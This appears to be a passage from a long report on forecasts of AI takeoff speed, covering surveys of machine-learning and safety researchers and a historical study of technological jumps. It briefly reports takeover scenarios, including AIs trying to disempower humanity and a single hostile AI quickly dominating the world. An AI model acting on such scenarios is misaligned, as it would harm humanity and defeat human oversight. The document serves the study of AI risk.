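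It is unclear whether this forecast is slow by Christiano's test. In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years at five years before full automation, 2.4 years at two years before, and 0.7 years at one year before. Rough interpolation gives 1.8- to 1.9-fold growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the forecast would narrowly count as fast, since a slow takeoff requires twofold growth. However, the medians do not all come from the same simulation, and Davidson thought the model's growth rates were too high because it leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

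He expected those delays to matter a lot. If developers succeeded in aligning AI, he thought it would take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. If they failed, its impact might come very suddenly, when the AIs realised that they could disempower humanity and tried to do so. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to do this before its economic impact reached $3 trillion a year. He considered that number especially unreliable, but it shows that he took Kokotajlo's warning seriously even though he expected continuous progress. In that case, AI would become dangerous while earning far less than the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano's version of slow takeoff predicts, even if its abilities had improved smoothly.

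## What surveys of machine-learning researchers recorded

Surveys are almost the only record of what most of the machine-learning researchers building AI systems thought about takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky, Christiano and the staff of Open Philanthropy argued about it in print for years. The best series for tracking change comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers the same three questions about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The answers hardly changed over those seven years. The date by which researchers expected human-level AI did change, but nearly all of the shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

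### Who answered

The series grew out of a survey that Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies (31%). The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied.

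AI Impacts instead wrote to people who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper on its first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. A fourth survey went out in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026.

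| Survey | Venues | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Two | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Six | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

Before its main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered payment to about a thousand researchers and none to another thousand (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were still only 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general.

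Each question had far fewer respondents than these totals because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, about 1,700 gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and about 300 answered each question on the intelligence explosion.

### What the questions asked

In these surveys, HLMI means that machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

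In the argument question, researchers rated how likely they found a short case for an intelligence explosion "to be broadly correct", choosing one of five probability bands. The argument was that once AI does almost all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general, including AI itself. The next step was that in under five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast.

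For the speed-up question, researchers had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", for example tenfold, "as a result of machine intelligence", both within two years of HLMI and within thirty.

The superintelligence question used the same assumption and the same two periods. Respondents estimated the likelihood of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", explained in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

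Respondents could accept the argument in the argument question without forecasting that the loop will make progress ten times faster, because the argument is only that it *could*. There is also no reference to HLMI in that question. The bar in the superintelligence question is lower than Bostrom's, since an AI no cleverer than HLMI would count if it cost far less to run.

### What researchers answered

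The table gives the 2016 and 2022 answers to the argument question, as reported in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
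| *All above 40%* | *51%* | *54%* | *53%* |
| *Likely or quite likely* | *29%* | *33%* | *29%* |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The other two questions asked for probabilities directly, and the table below gives the median answers.

| Median chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tenfold speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
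| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers were divided on the argument question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reports that a majority in every survey put the chance at about even or higher. In 2023, though, 71% also put it at about even or lower. The median answer, "about even", was only just in that band. In 2016 a shift of one or two percentage points would have made it "unlikely", and the slightly different figures in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put exactly half of the answers at 40% or below. Grace and her co-authors conclude, fairly, that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

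Most of these researchers had never expected a fast takeoff, as Bostrom defined it in 2014. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that vastly superhuman AI would arrive within two years of human-level AI, a pace that is fast or at the quick end of moderate in his categories. The median researcher in 2016 was therefore already more doubtful of a quick takeoff than Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and had less to revise.

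The medians are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Researchers thought a tenfold speed-up in technology more likely than vastly superhuman AI, both within two years and within thirty. Large numbers of cheap human-level AIs could speed up research before any single AI became vastly better than people, but even ten years of tenfold faster progress would equal a century at the old rate, and it would be surprising if AI were still not vastly better or cheaper by then. Different people answered the two questions in 2023, which may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that few of them had worked out in detail what would happen after HLMI.

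A different part of the survey asked about the strength of the feedback loop, though indirectly. AI Impacts asked how much less AI would have improved over the past decade if researchers had put in half as much effort. The median answer in 2022 was 25% less. Suppose progress is proportional to effort raised to some power *b*. Then

0.5^*b* = 0.75, which gives *b* ≈ 0.42

and making progress ten times faster takes 10^(1/*b*), or about 260 times as much effort. The 2016 median of 30% gives about 90 times. Neither figure rules out an explosion, because companies might be able to run that many copies of an AI researcher. But the answers imply strongly diminishing returns to adding researchers alone. Researchers thought cheaper computing had mattered more. If its cost had fallen only fivefold instead of twentyfold, the median respondent in 2022 thought, AI would have made 60% less progress. This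 is a rough guide at best. It extrapolates a long way from a question about halving effort, and in 2023 so many people answered 0% or 100% to questions of this kind that AI Impacts suspected some had misunderstood them.

### Researchers moved the date, but mostly in one year

AI Impacts asked about the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some researchers gave dates for HLMI, and others for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the date by which researchers as a group gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

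| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reported on the paper introduced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's report covers dates and risks but not the questions about an intelligence explosion, so the comparison between timing and takeoff ends in 2023.

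Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. The survey results suggest that researchers changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive, but hardly about what would follow it. Christiano and other safety writers, by contrast, had spent the years before 2022 revising their expectations of takeoff.

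Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, machine-learning researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year. The expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37, but only because time had passed. Their forecast date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. In 2016, AI Impacts had also asked about 18 narrower tasks, such as translating text or folding laundry. Researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of these to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

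The two forecasts for human-level AI should also be much closer together, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. In every survey, they were between 56 and 104 years apart. AI Impacts has suggested possible reasons, such as that people thought about particular jobs before answering about all of them, but doesn't know which is right. Even for HLMI alone, the answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

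AI Impacts never varied the wording of the explosion questions in this way, so the answers might be just as sensitive to phrasing. Keeping the wording fixed makes the years easier to compare, but researchers might give figures far from 20% or 80% if the questions were worded differently.

### Could a real change have been missed?

In 2023, 53% of 299 people gave the argument more than a 40% chance. The standard error of that share is

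√(0.53 × 0.47 / 299) ≈ 0.029

or just under three percentage points. For the change between 2016 and 2023 it is about 4.4 points, because both surveys contribute error. The measured rise of two points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about eleven.

If everyone's answer was in the middle of the band they chose, the average probability across all five bands was about 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023, with a standard error of less than two points each year. The average therefore probably changed by no more than about five points over the seven years. The clearest shift was between 2016 and 2022, when the share answering "likely" rose from 17% to 26% and the share answering "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%. Chance alone would not often produce a nine-point rise, but this one stands out partly because it is the largest of several possible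 comparisons, and the shift had partly reversed by 2023.

The medians for the other two questions are less informative, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 45 out of 100 researchers say 10%, 15 say 20% and 40 say 50%. The median is 20%. If eight of those who said 10% now say 50%, the median is still 20%, although the average has risen by more than three points. Answers could therefore have shifted this much between surveys while the median stayed at 20% in all three.

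The date of HLMI, by contrast, can move a long way when opinions shift only a little. AI Impacts fits a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each researcher's answers, giving the probability that HLMI arrives by year *t*. It then averages the *n* curves,

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher is sure that HLMI will come in the 2030s and another is sure that it will come in the 2090s. Their average is exactly 50% from 2040 to 2090. If either of them became slightly more or less confident, the reported date could jump by decades. Real answers are spread more evenly, but the date still depends on choices about how to fit and combine them, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out.

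Expressing the shift in dates as a change in probability makes the comparison fairer. In 2022 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the actual curve probably runs slightly above the line. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047, so the 13-year shift is a rise of perhaps 12 to 17 percentage points. Even a 12-point rise in the average answer to the argument question would almost certainly have been visible, but that average fell by about one point. A difference in sensitivity between the two measures therefore doesn't fully explain the contrast, at least on that question.

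### New people, the same answers

The surveys did not follow the same people over time, and the field grew quickly. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so many respondents would not have been eligible in 2016. The surveys therefore show that a largely new group of researchers gave the same answers about an intelligence explosion as the earlier group, not that individual researchers kept their opinions.

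The four venues added in 2023 probably had little effect on the results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Among researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities, a change this large in the forecast date of HLMI would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

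The paper also looked for signs that people with unusual views had been more willing to take part, and found none that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its effects on society. This makes it less likely that people with a cause dominated the survey, but it also suggests a more mundane reason for the stability. Researchers who have never thought much about what follows HLMI may give an offhand answer, and a new group asked in the same words seven years later may well give the same one. They had reason to revise the date because news about AI showed systems doing things they had expected to take longer, but it gave them no such direct evidence about the period after HLMI.

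In 2022 AI Impacts contacted people who had completed earlier surveys, to compare their old and new answers and see whether individuals had changed their minds. Its summary of the 2022 survey does not report the comparison.

### How far back the comparison goes

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. As a group, the respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, the same year as in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But Zhang's team had loosened the definition. Machines had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, instead of outperforming people at all of them. The same date therefore implies a somewhat later forecast.

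Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The result is at least a reason not to assume that individual researchers were steadily moving their forecasts earlier. The 2019 survey adds some evidence about dates but almost none about takeoff, and AI Impacts compares its own results with it mainly on how good or bad human-level AI would be.

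Müller and Bostrom did ask about takeoff. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked how soon after its arrival AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. AI Impacts' 2016 medians for the same periods were 10% and 50%, so experts might seem to have become much more doubtful about the thirty-year period within a few years.

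They probably had not, because Müller and Bostrom's sample included many people with a special interest in AGI. The 29 respondents from the list of most cited authors were more like the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and their medians were 5% and 50%. The thirty-year figure is the same as in 2016, although 29 people are too few to prove much. The surveys also define HLMI and superintelligence differently. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is less capable than AI Impacts' version, so it needs more progress to reach superintelligence, but Müller and Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be better than humans at most professions.

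The forecast dates are also hard to compare. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives 2057 as the median answer to its most similar question. AI Impacts had tightened the definition, partly because it feared that people in earlier surveys had imagined a fairly low level of ability. The 17-year difference may reflect the stricter definition and the different sample more than any loss of confidence between 2013 and 2016.

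### Nobody asked about jumps

Even with perfect samples, the questions about an intelligence explosion could not have recorded a shift in opinion from discontinuous to continuous takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity and Christiano did not, but both expected AI to improve AI until progress became very much faster. If every researcher had agreed with Yudkowsky in 2016 and with Christiano by 2023, nearly everyone would have called the explosion argument broadly correct in both years, and the survey would have recorded no change.

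The speed-up question is ambiguous for people who hold Christiano's view. He expected weaker AI to have sped up research enormously by the time human-level AI arrived. Someone who expects technology to be advancing ten times faster than today when HLMI appears would be nearly certain that the rate will "dramatically increase" within the next two years if they compare it with today's rate, but might think another tenfold rise unlikely if they compare it with the rate on the day HLMI arrives. The median of 20% therefore cannot be read as the share of researchers who believe in a jump, or as a forecast of how long takeoff will last.

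The superintelligence question comes closer to measuring takeoff speed, but AI could improve continuously or in a jump within the same two years. The definition of HLMI also makes a high answer hard to interpret. An AI counts as HLMI only when it can do every task, and by then it might already be vastly better than people at most of them, as Garfinkel expected. On that view, someone who expects decades of gradual progress before HLMI should still give a high probability to vastly superhuman AI soon afterwards, as a believer in sudden takeoff might.

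Most researchers said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023). These answers are consistent with gradual acceleration, but they may also reflect people's tendency to join and stay in areas that are doing well. Past acceleration also doesn't rule out a later jump.

The most direct comment on suddenness came in 2016, in answers to an open question from AI Impacts about what people who worry about AI most often misunderstand. Of the 74 researchers who described a misunderstanding, five said these people expected sudden or surprising events, and 13 said they underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress.

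## What safety researchers said when asked

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers the same questions, but nobody seems to have asked AI safety researchers the same question about takeoff more than once. The claim that most safety researchers came to expect a continuous takeoff is therefore based on interviews, one-off polls and what individuals chose to publish.

Three sources show most directly what safety researchers said when asked. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarised conversations that AI Impacts held in 2019. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers how an AI catastrophe would be most likely to happen for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), some of the team's members rated the claims in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin".

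| | Sample | Question | Result closest to takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts interviews, 2019 | Five researchers who were relatively optimistic about safety | Open discussion of why AI might be safe by default | All five seemed to expect no discontinuity |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of the 135 researchers invited | How to divide the risk among five scenarios and "other" | Each scenario, including a quick takeover by a single AI, got a median share of 10% to 12.5% |
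| DeepMind team, August 2022 | Eight members | Agreement with each of 43 claims | The claim that fast gains are likely was among the most disputed |

Another poll, which 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered in 2021, covered only how large the risk was.

### Five optimists

AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes a project to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe without special effort. The group interviewed Christiano, Hanson, Shah, the safety researcher Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. According to Bergal, all five "seemed to believe in non-discontinuous takeoff". The supporting notes cite Christiano's 2018 essay and quote Shah, Gleave and Hanson, but contain nothing from Davis. Hanson had held this view since 2008 and Christiano had published his in 2018, so the interviews added at most three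 people to those known to hold it. They also record only what people believed in 2019, not whether those beliefs had changed.

Shah put the most weight on continuity. His first reason for optimism was that a gradual takeoff lets people correct an AI while it is running, and that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction. He called slow takeoff "definitely a crux", but stressed that by "slow" he meant gradual, not necessarily slow in calendar time.

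His probabilities show how much depended on it. As *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* notes, he gave an unusually high chance, 90%, that AI would be safe without additional intervention. If takeoff was discontinuous, however, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. Discontinuous takeoffs cannot account for more than the whole of the remaining 10% risk, so if *d* is his probability of a discontinuity, then

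0.7 × *d* ≤ 0.1, which gives *d* ≤ 0.14

He therefore gave a discontinuity at most about a one-in-seven chance. This figure is rough, because he later called the 10% very non-robust and was even less sure of the 70%.

Gleave saw little reason to expect a discontinuity, since AI seemed to be advancing through more computation rather than fundamental insights. He also expected hundreds of times more people to work on safety once powerful AI was close, which would help at almost any takeoff speed if they started early enough. In *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave*, he put about 10% on safety being as hard as MIRI thought and 20–30% on researchers almost certainly solving it by default. That leaves 60–70% in between, where extra work could matter, so the label "safe by default" overstates his optimism.

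Bergal lists Christiano among those who were optimistic partly because they expected problems to be fixed as they appear, but the passage cited for this makes a weaker claim. In it, Christiano describes a common attitude in machine learning, that people will try many things and probably solve whatever goes wrong, and says that optimists and pessimists are probably divided most by whether they think this is right. Most of the reasons for optimism he gave elsewhere in the interview don't require progress to be continuous. He said the alignment problem might not arise, it might turn out to be easy, or developers might agree not to build dangerous systems.

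Of the five, Bergal quotes only Hanson on how opinion had moved. He thought that more people had distanced themselves from the sudden scenario over time, but had not offered as many new reasons to work on safety early. His account is useful, but he was the scenario's longest-standing critic and also complained that his opponents seldom engaged with him. Shah said that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff and that he did not clearly understand why.

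### Who speaks in public

In November 2019 a pseudonymous critic of 80,000 Hours wrote in *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* that most researchers seemed to be moving from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a softer one with widely distributed effects. The critic cited the interviews as a sign that leading researchers now expected AI to be safe by default. Shah answered that AI Impacts had been looking for people with that view, which created "a strong selection bias". Anyone looking for people who expected doom by default could have found them too.

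Another commenter doubted the claim about takeoff itself, because researchers' estimates varied widely and a few texts that leaned one way could not show how opinion was distributed. The commenter also suspected that people who expected an early and abrupt takeoff were less likely to discuss it publicly. They might fear looking like extremists or like fundraisers who spread fear, driving away recruits and donors, or drawing attention to the methods they considered most dangerous. The commenter called these reasons intuitions and speculation, having had very little contact with established safety researchers. Someone replied sceptically that people are more inclined to exaggerate risks than to hide them, and that this community rather admires frightening claims if the reasoning isn't obviously bad.

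Reluctance to publish would make abrupt takeoff look less popular than it is, but it would create a false trend only if researchers' willingness to publish changed over time. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect an abrupt takeoff and ten of them publish their view, while 30 of the other 60 publish theirs. A quarter of the published opinions will then favor abrupt takeoff. If each group keeps publishing at the same rate, that share will shrink only if people change their minds or different people join the field. But if only four of the 40 publish, the share falls to 12% even though nobody has changed their mind.

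There is some reason to think this happened. By 2019 MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with fast takeoff, had stopped publishing much of its research, shortly after Christiano and AI Impacts published the case for continuity. But MIRI withheld research more than forecasts, and Yudkowsky defended an abrupt takeoff at length in public in 2021 and 2022. The AI Impacts interviews are less exposed to this problem because the interviewers did not plan to publish them at the time, although participants could edit the transcripts before publication. The choice of participants biased those results far more than any reluctance to speak did.

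An anonymous poll could separate the two explanations. The organisers would need to invite everyone on a fixed list of safety researchers, ask about jumps and calendar speed in separate questions, and compare researchers who had published on takeoff with those who had not. If both groups gave similar answers, the published texts would be a fair guide to the field's views. If those who had not published on takeoff expected jumps much more often, the second commenter would be right about the bias. To show that opinion had changed, the organisers would also have to poll the same people again a few years later.

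### A poll that asked about changed minds

Clarke and colleagues surveyed researchers invited from a dozen organisations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts and Bostrom's institute, along with some independent researchers, and reported the results anonymously. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In the scenario called "Superintelligence", a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. One scenario came from each half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the last two were war and deliberate misuse.

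Dividing the risk equally among the five scenarios and "other" would give each about 17%. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, so most respondents did not see it as the main way AI could end in catastrophe. They disagreed a great deal, though, and at least one gave it 70% or more. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

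The most important result is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. This is the closest any figure from these years comes to measuring a shift away from Bostrom's picture. The result is hard to explain by who chose to publish, since respondents did not have to defend their answers in public.

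The survey doesn't show that most of the field had lowered their estimates, because 60 of the 135 people invited did not reply. If everyone who replied answered this question, about 52 people had lowered their estimates. The share of all those invited who had done so would then be between 38%, if none of the other 60 had, and 83%, if all of them had.

The figure is also a poor measure of beliefs about takeoff. Clarke and colleagues warned that people might have lowered their estimate because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first, even though they found a fast takeoff as plausible as before. For example, if a researcher sees a 4% chance of catastrophe from a sudden superintelligence and a 1% chance from everything else, sudden superintelligence makes up 80% of the risk. If the researcher then reads about other dangers and raises the 1% to 12%, sudden superintelligence's share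 falls to 25%, even though the researcher's view of takeoff hasn't changed. Such shifts may well have been common, since almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The scenario also combines a quick takeoff with a single dominant AI. Someone who came to agree with Hanson that rival projects would stay close together would have lowered their estimate even if they still expected very fast progress. A continuous takeoff can also fit the scenario if it is quick and one project leads. Respondents were relying on memory, and their first year in the field might have been 2010 or 2019. In the discussion below the survey, one of its organisers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" and acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped. The survey is fairly good evidence that many researchers had moved away from the particular scenario in *Superintelligence*,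 but much weaker evidence that they had come to expect a continuous takeoff.

### Disagreement inside DeepMind

Two years later, members of DeepMind's alignment team gave more specific answers when they rated Yudkowsky's claims. They largely agreed that nothing is special about human-level ability, so AI will not stop there, though one of them added that this did not imply a discontinuity. They also largely agreed that some problems might first appear only in dangerous situations, which limits what developers can learn from weaker systems.

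The team was much more divided over Yudkowsky's claim that fast gains in ability are likely and could break many safety measures at once. One member agreed, expecting AI development and the world at large to "get very crazy very fast" once AI was roughly at human level. Another mostly agreed but pointed out that fast need not mean discontinuous. A third doubted that fast gains were likely but accepted that they would break safety measures if they came. Someone commented that a related claim relied on the sharp left turn, which they did not think was that likely. The team also disagreed about whether many alignment problems would stay hidden until AI became dangerous, and some members expected to be able to demonstrate them earlier, in weaker systems.

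*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists "Will capabilities increase smoothly?" among the questions behind the most controversial claims. So the group still disagreed about continuity in 2022, although Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper made approximate continuity one of its basic assumptions. Eight people are too few to represent even one company, and their ratings don't show their views precisely. Members often chose a rating near the middle when they agreed with a statement but thought it less alarming than Yudkowsky did.

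More than a year later, the organiser had not repeated the poll, but guessed that the team's opinions were much the same or had moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. The organiser had hoped that other groups would run the poll. A few people asked for the template, but apparently nobody used it.

### Later interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes a later series of interviews that did cover takeoff, held with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It defines a "hard takeoff" as one in which AI able to do most AI research leads to human-level AI and superintelligence within months, days or hours. Four people considered this likely and one considered it unlikely. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, and warned readers not to count the other twelve as disagreeing. None of the four was from MIRI, because nobody from there was available to take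 part.

This need not contradict the supposed move towards continuity, because the definition covers calendar speed and does not mention jumps. Someone who expected a smooth takeoff lasting six months would count as believing in a hard takeoff. David Krueger, one of the researchers interviewed, thought it highly plausible that the world could go from near-normality to superhuman AI "running amok" in less than a month. But he was starting from a world where very capable AI was already widely used and causing disruption, as gradualists expect. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

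Krueger also helped to run a more recent series of interviews, with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The participants generally expected AI to change gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The participants were AI researchers in general, so the results cannot show whether safety researchers had changed their minds.

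The research group CaML now runs monthly polls with panels of alignment researchers. A panel of 15 answered the questions in CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*. The notes to those questions cover topics such as benchmarks, role-playing by AI models, and animal and digital suffering, but not takeoff. One reader wrote that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. Answers to a question about "slow takeoff" would also depend on how the term was defined.

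## Whether progress jumps: the record of technology and of AI

History can show whether technologies advance in jumps, which opinion polls cannot. AI Impacts spent about five years studying this question, and Grace (2015) explained why at the start. Forecasters can extrapolate from test scores or from the rate at which machines replace workers if AI improves gradually, but such figures are much less informative if it is likely to arrive abruptly.

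AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from readers and friends, some from people hoping for a cash reward, and some from image searches for steep graphs. The group favored cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

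For each new record, the researchers converted the improvement into years at the earlier rate and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

size of jump = improvement / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

In the group's example, a quantity was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the group would count it as a jump of 95 years. The group recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

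For exponential trends, the calculation uses doublings. Over about 1,100 years, the best explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to nearly twice its strength. That is less than two doublings, so each took at least 550 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That added more than eleven doublings, or over 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and other ways of drawing the earlier trend give more than 3,000.

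This jump is separate from Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a reactor. Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is only about the chain reaction inside a single pile. Explosives became so much stronger because physicists switched from chemical to nuclear energy, and there was no energy source of intermediate strength. She saw no obvious equivalent in AI. So the bomb shows that enormous jumps can happen, but gives little reason to expect one from a chain reaction of self-improvement.

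Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a simpler case. The highest known superconducting temperature had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, and physicists thought the limit was about 30 kelvin. A ceramic reached 35 kelvin in 1986, and another reached 93 the next year. That 58-kelvin rise would have taken 141 years at the old rate, so it came 140 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the later rate at 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the same rise would have taken about ten years.

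Jumps often come with a faster trend like this. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She checked this only quickly, but if the pattern is real, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress soon.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, among them the Pyramid of Djoser and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The average trend had such a jump only about once in a thousand years, but these jumps made up about 14% of its total progress because each was so large. The yearly rate is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year, while the share of progress is better for estimating whether AI will pass a particular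 level, such as human ability, in the middle of a jump. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### What the choice of cases and measures does

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so its figures do not describe technology in general. The group acknowledged this and called its results a loose upper bound. If so, the bias strengthens the case for continuity, since even a deliberate search found only ten events with large, robust jumps. But the researchers covered some trends only for short periods, and they found many jumps where they were not particularly looking. A random sample would be better evidence, but good data are rarely available for trends chosen at random.

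A commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* raised the more basic objection that nobody has experience of developing AGI, and that people can get whatever pattern they like from history by choosing which technology to compare it with. Cherry-picking 38 trends is harder than cherry-picking one, but even a perfect sample of other technologies could not show that AI will behave like most of them.

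The choice of measure causes more trouble, because it can create a jump or make one disappear. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message of 140 characters, that speed represented about 2,000 years of progress, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve for warships.

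Even the atomic bomb did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The same energy from one of the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of development costs. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

AI Impacts had partial answers. It counted events as well as trends, because anyone can invent endless similar trends, and it left out measures that nobody tries to improve. It also found that trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. Measures closer to a product's main purpose jumped less often, which fits Christiano's expectation that whatever investors pay for will improve smoothly.

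It is less reassuring about danger, because a government that wants to destroy a city with one aircraft needs a bomb that is powerful for its weight and will pay a great deal for it. The city's residents could not have foreseen the danger by tracking the cost of explosives per ton of TNT equivalent.

### Eleven reasons why AI might be different

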